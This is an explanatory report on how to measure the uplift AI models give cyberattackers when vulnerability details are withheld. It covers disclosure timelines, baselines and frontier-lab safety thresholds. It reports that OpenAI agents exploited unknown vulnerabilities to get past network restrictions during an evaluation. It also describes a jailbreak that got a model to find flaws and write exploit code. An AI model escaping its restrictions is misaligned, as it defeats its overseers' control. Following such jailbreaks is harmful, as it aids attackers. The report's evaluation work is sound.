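# Measuring AI uplift in hacking when some vulnerability details are kept from the public

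## Uplift, software flaws and the problem of withheld details

In hacking, uplift means how much more likely, faster or cheaper an attack becomes when the attacker has a particular AI model. AI developers use it to decide which cybersecurity requests a model should refuse. An answer adds little danger if anyone could find it with a search engine, but a great deal if it lets someone break into a hospital's network that they could not otherwise have reached. Refusing every request would hinder defenders, because much of this knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the large developers' industry body, points out that a defender has to identify a vulnerability before patching it, just as an attacker does before exploiting it.

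Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing against a baseline of what a given attacker could do on a given date without the model under test. This baseline is hard to establish because much of the knowledge about software flaws is not public. People who find flaws deliberately withhold some details, for a few weeks or permanently, and others sell what they find.

### The life of a flaw

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, makes a file-transfer server and publishes its source code. Three years ago one of its programmers left out a check, and nobody has noticed yet. The omission is a vulnerability (or flaw), a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make the system do something it should not.

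On day 0, a researcher notices the vulnerability. She writes a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real. An exploit is any code or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Larkfield has no fix, so the vulnerability is a zero-day. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explains that the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the vulnerability.

She could publish everything at once, which is full disclosure, or sell to an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. Instead she writes privately to Larkfield on day 3 and promises to publish nothing until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. This is coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Coordinated disclosure remains official practice. In July 2026, American, Japanese and Dutch agencies put their names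 to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

Embargoes don't always hold. Someone outside the embargo may find the same flaw independently, which the field calls rediscovery, and has no duty to keep it secret. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, the security writer Jericho (2026) argues that this old risk has become much greater, and that an embargo is less likely to hold with each vendor added. Two companies may be able to keep the secret, but twenty probably won't. A participant that develops its code in the open can end the embargo by publishing its fix.

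Larkfield does something close to that. On day 40 an engineer adds the fix to the public code repository under a dull description, but the company doesn't ship the new version until day 47. During that week, anyone who reads the repository can see the fix while customers are still waiting for it. The sequence is realistic. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes the same order of events for Firefox. Developers put a security patch into the public code, merged it into the release versions, and then shipped the update. Sometimes they announced the vulnerability only weeks after shipping.

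The release on day 47 comes with an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions and the severity, and an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The advisory leaves out the input that triggers the flaw. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, by CERT/CC, the oldest organisation that mediates between researchers and vendors, describes this as typical of coordinated disclosure, which holds back critical details such as the proof of concept to slow down anyone trying to reconstruct the attack. According to *AutoEG* (2026), a paper on automatic exploit generation, public descriptions mostly omit the precise triggering conditions, the structure of the request, the limits on its parameters and the assumptions about the environment. Working code is usually not available elsewhere either. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found public exploit code for 3,164 of the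 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities they examined, about 4 per cent. This report uses "withheld details" to mean all such information that disclosure practice keeps from the public, temporarily or permanently.

The flaw is now an n-day, meaning it is publicly known and patched but still present on every server whose owner has not updated. On day 61 a stranger compares the old and new versions, works out what changed and publishes his own proof of concept. On day 66 a security firm sees the first attack. The time to exploit is 19 days counted from the patch and five counted from the proof of concept, so the figure is meaningful only if its starting point is given. By day 200 nine in ten servers run the fixed version, but the rest may stay vulnerable for years.

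With real flaws, events do not always happen in the order they did at Larkfield. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, the vendor has a fix ready, the fix reaches users, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. It allows for vendors that fix a flaw silently, so that users have the fix before the public learns of the flaw. Attacks can also come first, before the vendor knows about the flaw.

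### Uplift as a difference

For an attacker *a* at time *t*, define uplift as

U(a, t) = P(a succeeds at t with the model) − P(a succeeds at t without it).

The second term is the baseline. "Without it" means without the model under test, so the baseline can still include computers, colleagues and other AI models. "Success" needs a definition that includes a target and a deadline, because breaking into one particular server within a week is a different event from breaking into any server within a year.

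The notation is useful because "uplift" is used in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives several examples. A RAND paper counts any rise in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Security Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions when it used the term, meant the improvement from one model version to the next. The guidelines propose that a sound claim should state the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. Most of these details specify *a*, *t* and the baseline.

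When uplift is measured as a difference in the probability of success, an attacker who already succeeds 95 times in 100 can gain at most five percentage points, however much work the model saves. For such attackers, it is better to compare the hours or dollars they need for a given result with and without the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports both completion rates and speeds from a RAND trial with 157 participants. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained people. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither the speed differences nor most of the completion estimates were statistically significant, so these numbers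 are more useful as an illustration of the units than as a finding about 2025's models, let alone today's.

Cheaper attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success when the attacker can try more than once. Suppose a gang has $10,000, an attempt costs $2,000, and each attempt on a fresh target has a 10 per cent chance of working. Five attempts give a 41 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵). If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to $500 without making it more likely to work, the gang can make twenty attempts, and the chance rises to 88 per cent. The uplift is then 47 percentage points over the whole campaign, even though it is zero for each attempt.

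Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish these effects: "efficacy uplift" for the probability that an attack works, "volume uplift" for the number of attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Their nine models of attack types multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. No single quantity accounted for most of the AI effect. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because the estimates came from expert judgement and from language models standing in for experts. Still, an evaluation that measures only the success rate of one attempt does not measure the other three quantities.

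### What counts as already available

Suppose someone asks a model on day 50, three days after Larkfield's patch, how to attack an unpatched server. The model supplies the missing trigger and a working exploit. How much uplift did it provide?

Treating everything that somebody knows as already available can understate uplift. The researcher and Larkfield's engineers know the trigger, and perhaps a broker's customer bought it last year, so by this measure the model has added nothing. By the same measure, a model that published every report now under embargo would also add nothing, since every such report has an author and a reader.

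The opposite approach counts only published documents as available without AI. The advisory does not contain the trigger, so the whole attack is attributed to the model. This overstates the uplift, because the patch is public and a competent reverse engineer can compare the patched and unpatched versions of the program without AI. Under this approach, the model gets blamed for what skilled attackers work out or buy for themselves, and its developer ends up refusing to discuss patches with the administrators who have to install them.

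The formula avoids both mistakes because its baseline is specific to one attacker on one date. The table applies the formula to Larkfield, using invented figures. Success means breaking into one chosen server within a week. Each cell gives the chance of success without the model, the chance with it, and the uplift in percentage points.

| Attacker | Day 20 (embargo) | Day 50 (patch and advisory out) | Day 70 (proof of concept public) |
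|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% → 50%, U = 50 | 1% → 45%, U = 44 | 20% → 40%, U = 20 |
| Skilled reverse engineer with no inside source | 2% → 90%, U = 88 | 60% → 85%, U = 25 | 80% → 80%, U = 0 |
| Customer of an exploit broker who already holds the exploit | 90% → 90%, U = 0 | 85% → 85%, U = 0 | 80% → 80%, U = 0 |

Measured uplift would be zero in every cell if the baseline included everything that anyone knows. If it included only published documents, the reverse engineer's baseline on day 50 would be the same as on day 20, and the measured uplift would be 83 points instead of the true 25.

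The table also shows that skilled attackers, who can do everything except guess the withheld details, gain the most during the embargo. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' safety frameworks focus mainly on AI lowering the barrier for low-skilled actors and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled ones. The frameworks could therefore miss the attackers who gain the most when details are withheld.

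The definition is fine in principle, but the data needed to apply it are scarcest where they matter most. CERT/CC left the event "a hidden exploit exists" out of its model because observers nearly always have to infer it from something else, such as an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined open records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date public disclosure for 98 per cent of them, but could not date the report to the vendor for any. They had a discovery date for fewer than a tenth, and all but one of those dates came from the software distributor Red Hat and recorded when Red Hat heard of the flaw. They had a dated public proof of concept for only 36 per cent. Some of the remaining 64 per cent surely had public exploits that the records missed. Even so, the figure suggests that attackers often work from something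 other than published code, and that a baseline made of published code alone would be too low.

### Fact, skill and labour

A model that helps with the Larkfield attack may supply a hidden fact, the skill to derive that fact from public traces, or the labour of using it. A single success rate does not distinguish between these kinds of help.

The hidden fact is the trigger itself. A model could have it because a private report ended up in its training data, or because someone connected the model to a confidential bug tracker. The fact is most useful under embargo and almost useless after day 61, when the stranger's proof of concept appears. To measure how much the fact contributes, an evaluator has to know what was public on the day of the test and whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out, which nobody can tell from the answer alone.

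The stranger on day 61 had no secret information, only two versions of a program and the skill to read them. Unlike a fact, that skill does not expire, because it can be applied to every new patch. Skill can be measured by withholding the fact. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, did this by testing AI systems in five software environments without public solutions, including vulnerabilities that they had reported privately and that the vendors had not yet fixed. The seven systems' average attack scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The better systems could therefore make real progress on flaws that no advisory described. AI systems also do not always need a trace to start from. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation, exploited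 previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past network restrictions. Keeping a detail out of the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model cannot produce it.

Labour is everything between knowing how an attack works and having carried it out. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, insist that a bug, a vulnerability, a proof of concept, a chain of exploits and an accepted fix are different products with different costs. An input that crashes a program may give an attacker nothing useful, and an exploit that works in a test setup may fail against a hardened target. They write the cost of a finding with proven impact as

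C = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N × π_s × π_e),

where the top line adds up the costs of generating candidate flaws, validating them and establishing their impact, N is the number of candidates, π_s the share that are genuine vulnerabilities and π_e the share of those that someone could exploit. They had defenders in mind, but attackers face similar sums. If one candidate in ten is genuine and one in five of those is exploitable, a thousand candidates yield twenty usable flaws, and the twenty have to carry the cost of checking all thousand. A model that only speeds up the checking changes what is worth attacking.

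Tests on a single target are bad at detecting whether AI makes more software worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that software with a few hundred users has long been easy to attack but mostly safe, because the proceeds would not pay for an expert's time. An expert given one such program in a laboratory will break it with or without AI, so the measured uplift is zero. Outside the laboratory, experts have not bothered with such programs, but they might if AI makes the labour cheap enough. Measuring hours, dollars and the number of targets would detect that change.

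Skill and labour are hard to separate in people. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, and distinguish it from an "execution" boost across all the tasks. The final completion rate alone would not have shown the difference.

An evaluator also cannot measure the three contributions separately and add them up. Suppose an attack needs all three, and a novice has a 10 per cent chance of getting the fact, a 10 per cent chance of having the skill to use it, and a 50 per cent chance of finishing the work in time. If these are independent, his chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. Giving him only the fact raises it to 5 per cent, and so does giving him only the skill. Giving him both raises it to 50 per cent, a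 gain of 49.5 points, while the separate gains add up to only 9. In practice the three are not independent, because once a patch is out, a skilled person can use it to work out the fact. Experiments therefore have to test combinations as well as the parts. A model that looks harmless when it supplies the fact to people without skill, or skill to people without the fact, may look dangerous when it supplies both.

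## Choosing what to compare the model with

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, so its size depends on what else the attacker has. That might be a search engine, a set of hacking tools, last year's AI model or an exploit bought from a broker. Each comparison gives a different figure for the same answer from the model, so an evaluator has to choose one.

### The idea of marginal risk

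In AI, this kind of difference is usually called marginal risk, and the usual reference is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). This position paper is about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. It asks how much risk these models add relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Kapoor and colleagues thought much of the debate was confused because people hadn't said what they were comparing the models with. For example, some researchers warned, correctly, that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied, also correctly, that the same information was already on the internet.

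Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method builds on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the models. Next she looks for evidence that the models add risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states her assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

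Kapoor and colleagues used automated vulnerability detection as their worked example for cybersecurity. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free penetration-testing toolkit. Defenders could run the same tools first, and some companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They also warned that other threats, such as writing malware, needed a separate analysis.

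That verdict described early 2024 and no longer holds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The method has held up better than the verdict, but as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, which matters for decisions about refusals.

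*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends expressing the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent triples it but adds only 0.2 percentage points. Raising a reverse engineer's chance from 60 to 85 per cent adds 25 points, though it multiplies the chance by only about 1.4.

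### Testing the comparisons on a withheld trigger

The example of Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the flawed file-transfer server, shows how much the comparison matters. The table covers the skilled reverse engineer on day 20, during the embargo, and on day 50, when the patch is out but the input that triggers the flaw is still unpublished. With the model under test, his chance of breaking into one chosen server within a week is 90 per cent on day 20 and 85 per cent on day 50. These figures are again invented. Each cell gives his chance without the model and the resulting uplift in percentage points.

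| What he has without the model | Day 20 (embargo) | Day 50 (patch and advisory out) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2%, U = 88 | 2%, U = 83 |
| Web search and ordinary hacking tools | 2%, U = 88 | 60%, U = 25 |
| The same, plus the developer's previous model | 10%, U = 80 | 70%, U = 15 |
| The same, plus the best rival model | 85%, U = 5 | 84%, U = 1 |
| An exploit he has already bought | 90%, U = 0 | 85%, U = 0 |

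According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of uplift in cyber and weapons risks typically compare a model's output, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find on the internet. A web search baseline is easy to arrange and suits questions about old, well-documented flaws. But this baseline, like any made only of published documents, can overstate the uplift when a vulnerability's trigger is withheld. It also no longer excludes AI, since the large search engines now answer many queries with a language model.

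Adding ordinary tools to the baseline makes no difference on day 20, because there is no patch to examine yet. On day 50 it removes most of the measured uplift, because comparing two versions of a program is routine work for him. A novice would gain much less from the same tools, so an evaluator who includes tools in the baseline has to say who is using them.

A comparison with the developer's previous model shows what a new release changes, but it is a poor measure of the total danger, because the previous model may already have added a lot. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists the previous model as one of several possible baselines, along with human performance, the state of the world at some past date, and a competitor's model.

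During the embargo, including the rival model in the comparison cuts the measured uplift from 80 points to 5, while the choice between web search and hacking tools makes no difference. Rival models therefore affect the comparison most when the fewest vulnerability details are public.

The last row counts everything this attacker already has, so it is the right baseline for him. But an evaluator rarely knows who has bought what, and a developer who used this baseline for everyone would be assuming that every user buys from a broker.

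### What "material uplift" leaves open

AI developers write documents, usually called safety frameworks, that describe which dangers trigger stronger safeguards. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 sets its cyber threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The uplift must enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive operations, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool.

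The phrase "publicly available" is easy to apply to Larkfield on day 20, when neither the trigger nor the patch is public. It is harder to apply on day 50, when the patch is public but the trigger is not. An exploit on sale from a broker is obtainable but not public. It is also unclear whether a rival's chatbot counts as a tool, though Williams and colleagues read Amazon's wording as possibly including other models.

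Other developers use different tests. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold required "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Microsoft's "high" level required "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and its framework explicitly included available open-weight models in the comparison. OpenAI's "high" level applied to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since issued new versions of their frameworks, which *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* dates to 26 May and 17 April 2026 respectively.

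Meta's 2025 framework had the strictest causal test. A model reached the framework's critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a broker sells the exploit, or a rival model can write it, no single model is essential, and a literal reader could conclude that none of them reached the threshold.

Amazon's framework explains in a footnote what an uplift study is, but gives no figure for "material". The Forum, of which Amazon is a member, concedes that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are ambiguous, and that companies are hard to compare because developers have to use their own judgement. In an outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.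 They found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without measurable conditions. They also noted that Google DeepMind had replaced two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with a single, less precise one. They scored published documents, so a company may have a stricter number in private, but outsiders can't hold the company to it.

Defining "material" uplift as a number would also determine how large a trial has to be. Under the usual statistical conventions (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power), distinguishing a 40 per cent success rate from 20 per cent takes about 80 people in each group. Distinguishing 25 per cent from 20 per cent takes about 1,100. If "material" could mean either difference, a developer can run the smaller trial, find nothing significant and report no material uplift.

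The documents that guide models' everyday answers raise similar problems. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, one factor a model should weigh before helping with a risky request is how much its help adds beyond what is freely available. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out detailed, actionable steps for causing serious harm, a test that depends more on the answer's content than on its availability. Neither test fits information that is obtainable but restricted. A broker's exploit is not freely available, so under Anthropic's test a model that reproduced it would be adding a great deal, even for a customer who already owned it. That is probably the right result for a refusal policy, since the model can't tell who the customers are.

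### How a baseline moves

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. One of the scale's four axes is "capability gain", which Anthropic equates with uplift. It measures how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what he already has, including scanners, fuzzers, public exploit frameworks and comparable publicly deployed resources. The other axes measure how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

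The top score for capability gain is 4, given to output that matches the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because, if a model produces many candidate attacks and only an expert can tell which ones work, the attacker still has to supply the expertise. A score of zero ends the assessment, and the jailbreak gets the lowest overall rating whatever its other properties.

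Anthropic illustrates the axis with three hypothetical cases about Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. In each case, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw. Two cases take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic treats finding the flaw before public disclosure as a major gain for an attacker. The third case takes place today, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing each time, but the gain differs because, as Anthropic puts it, "the baseline moved".

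The two dates are easy to score because one comes before anybody else could find the flaw and the other long after everybody could. Most withheld details fall in between. On day 50 at Larkfield, a scanner can recognise the old version number and report that a server is vulnerable. The model's gain is therefore zero if the evaluator asks whether existing tools can find the flaw, but it may be large if she asks whether they can supply the trigger, which they can't. She has to compare the model's actual output with that of other tools, not just check whether the flaw is listed in a public catalogue.

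The choice of baseline also matters a lot because, under the zero rule, it can end the assessment before anyone looks at scale. Suppose a model finds a well-known kind of flaw in ten thousand obscure programs overnight. An existing tool could find each of these flaws, so an evaluator who looks only at ability might score the gain as zero, even though the model has greatly reduced the labour needed to attack so many programs. Output that accelerates experts does earn credit under Anthropic's wording, so an evaluator can count saved labour under this axis, but she has to do so deliberately.

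### Whether rival models should count

Anthropic's rules for its own models already use rival models as a baseline. One category of cyber request, "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, covers finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and Anthropic aims to block it. When many other models could find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let its model find and fix it.

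Events in June 2026 challenged this reasoning. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

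When the baseline included rival models, the uplift was about zero. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the comparison showing almost no uplift. Its post also doesn't describe how much direction the other models received, and recognising a flaw when somebody points to the right part of a program is easier than finding it unaided.

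The argument for including rival models in the comparison is that attackers can use them. If three other models will answer a question, refusing it inconveniences the administrator who asked but barely slows down a criminal, who can use one of the others. Williams and colleagues quote a similar argument from OpenAI's framework, that OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk once another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues cite a related point from the Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

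Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They think this is unusual, although European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a regulator is unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more passenger deaths.

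They also doubt that companies can establish what the argument requires. A company would have to show that the rival model has the dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to determine whether even their own models have a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it was still trying to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

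For misuse, the last claim also depends on how attackers behave. They would have to know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The third matters especially when details are withheld, because one model might work out the trigger from a patch while another is better at turning it into a working attack. Comparing each model with the other could then show no uplift from either, even though together they make the attack possible.

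Comparing each new model only with the best existing one can also hide a large total increase in risk, even if every measurement is right. Suppose novices had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at some attack before modern AI, and developers treat any increase below 5 points as immaterial. If each new model adds 4 points to what the best existing model offers, the chance after ten releases is 50 per cent, yet every developer has truthfully reported an immaterial increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the full 40-point increase, while a post-AI baseline would show only the latest 4 points because it includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they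 used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that shifting baselines can let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry.

Standards can also fall abruptly when one careless company gives all the others a reason to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the others might not even wait for that to happen. If a company may count the risk it expects from competitors' future systems, each can behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. OpenAI's framework partly guards against this by committing the company to relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer's model is dangerous, to announce the change publicly, and to stay more protective than that developer. These commitments would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its standards could still fall in response to that company's.

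Evaluators should probably calculate both figures and use them for different decisions. To decide whether a model should refuse a particular request, they should include rival models in the baseline to the extent that the attacker could use them. An open-weight model with the necessary ability counts fully, because its developer cannot recall it or monitor its use. A rival's hosted model counts for less, because it may refuse the request and its developer can tighten its safeguards later. To judge how dangerous AI has become overall, evaluators should keep the baseline fixed at a date before modern AI.

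The decision to release a new open-weight model falls under the second question, because nobody can undo the release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be valuable, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier models.

### What the evaluator must write down

Murray and colleagues state their baseline explicitly. Each of their scenarios specifies an attacker, a target and a route of attack. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application, encrypts its files and threatens to publish them. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimate how much AI adds, so readers can see what is being compared even if they dispute the numbers.

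A test of one model on one withheld detail needs a more specific record. The record for the Larkfield attack on day 50 might look like this.

| Choice | Example entry | How the result changes with a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One reverse engineer with five years' experience and no inside source | A novice may be unable to use the patch at all |
| Date | Day 50, with no later material allowed | From day 61 a search finds the stranger's proof of concept |
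| Budget | 40 hours and $2,000 | With far more money he might buy the exploit |
| Permitted sources | Public web pages, both versions of the program, free tools, and open-weight models released by day 50 | A fixed pre-AI baseline would leave out the models |
| Outcome | Access to one chosen test server within a week | Merely identifying the flaw is much easier |

The entries have to be consistent with one another. For example, a $2,000 budget has little effect if the sources exclude everything that costs money, and a date has little effect if participants can search today's web. The evaluator should also write the record before she sees any results. Otherwise she could add a rival model to the permitted sources after seeing an alarming score, or switch the comparison to web search when she wants the product to look impressive.

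The permitted sources are the hardest part of the baseline to get right. An evaluator can name the advisory, the patch and the tools, but she may not know whether a private report is circulating among twenty vendors or whether someone has posted the input that triggers the vulnerability on an obscure forum. If someone has posted it, her baseline is too low and she will credit the model with revealing information that was already public.

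## Finding out what disclosure rules hold back

An evaluator can't list the vulnerability details that other people are withholding, but she can learn the disclosure rules that determine which details stay private, who holds them and when they are published. Today's rules are compromises, and they are easier to understand if you know the argument that led to them.

### Private lists and public ones

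From 1989 to 1991 Neil Gorsuch ran a mailing list called Security-Digest, better known as Zardoz. Unix administrators used it to describe weaknesses in computer systems and where to find them. Gorsuch approved each subscriber himself, mostly by checking that the request came from a system administrator's account. Subscribers worried that their posts would reach hackers, and the posts did. Hackers searched for archives of the list, and it was widely known among them that copies were circulating. One subscriber, Chris Torek, discussed how to devise an exploit from a general description of a flaw, as reverse engineers do today with vague advisories.

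CERT (now CERT/CC), set up after a self-spreading program disrupted the early internet in 1988, relied on secrecy too. It privately passed reports to vendors and published an advisory once there was a fix, but it could not make a vendor write one. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 for people who had lost patience with this. Members could publish a flaw whether or not the vendor had responded. Elias Levy, who moderated the list from 1996 to 2001, recalled that vendors weren't making patches, so subscribers worked out how to fix the software themselves. Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000.

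Even a public list can give some people a head start. In 2002 the security company Symantec bought the owner of the public mailing list Bugtraq. The same year, critics who thought the list had gotten worse started a rival called Full-Disclosure. Researchers later noticed that Bugtraq posts waited for a moderator over weekends, while information from some of them went into DeepSight, Symantec's paid service. Bugtraq fell silent in 2021, and Jonathan Brossard relaunched it in August 2026. Jeff Moss, founder of the hacker conference DEF CON, wrote to welcome it and raised the old question of whether disclosure should be full or coordinated.

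### The argument over publication

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier argued for publication in a 2007 essay for *CSO Online*, calling full disclosure "a damned good idea". His main argument was that users bear most of the losses from a flaw, so a vendor that hears of one privately has little reason to spend money fixing it. Publication embarrasses the vendor into fixing it. He thought secrecy wouldn't protect users, because attackers can find flaws themselves and vendors don't reliably fix flaws that nobody else knows about.

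Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the vendors' case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had just spread through Microsoft's products, and Culp blamed researchers for publishing the techniques that the worms' writers used. He accepted announcing that a flaw existed but objected to publishing step-by-step instructions and working exploit code. He argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how a flaw works to install the patch.

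Supporters of publication reply that administrators need the details. Without knowing what triggers the flaw, they can't check whether the patch works, test their own unusual configuration or write a rule that detects attacks. If there is no patch, the details may be all they have. Culp's side replies that few users have the skill to do any of this, whereas published code lets low-skilled attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. Culp also warned that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would become less open. Schneier thought the milder alternative, telling the vendor first, worked only because the vendor knew the researcher could publish.

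Much of this comes down to what attackers would know if nobody published. If many of them already have the flaw, publication costs users little and secrecy mostly keeps defenders in the dark. If none do, publication hands them an attack. Neither side could measure this, and it is the same unknown that makes an AI model's uplift hard to calculate. (Later studies have measured what happens to attacks after disclosure.)

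As a compromise, CERT/CC announced in October 2000 that it would normally disclose vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

### Why a deadline can work

The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu analysed this kind of compromise in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A planner who cares about everyone's costs chooses the day T on which the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses the day τ on which it releases a patch. Patching sooner costs the vendor more, and patching later costs users more, especially once the flaw is public. In simplified form, the vendor minimises

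C(τ) + λL(τ, T),

where C is the cost of producing the patch, L is the users' losses and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of those losses that the vendor feels through lost sales or reputation. The planner wants to minimise C + L. Because λ is less than 1, a vendor left alone patches later than the planner would like.

To illustrate the effect of a deadline with invented figures, suppose users lose $1,000 for each day the flaw is secret and unpatched, because a few attackers find it anyway, and $9,000 for each day it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a cost equal to a quarter of these losses. A patch ready on day τ costs the vendor $3,600,000 divided by τ, so a patch in 60 days costs $60,000 and one in 40 days costs $90,000. For simplicity, assume the patch ends all losses immediately.

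| Deadline | Day the vendor patches | Users' losses | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 90 | 90 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 30 | 40 | $120,000 | $90,000 | $210,000 |
| Immediate publication | 40 | $360,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 |

The 60-day deadline is best, and it exposes nobody because the vendor patches just in time. The 30-day deadline is worse than having none, because missing it by ten days costs the vendor less than meeting it, and during those ten days users run software with a public, unpatched flaw.

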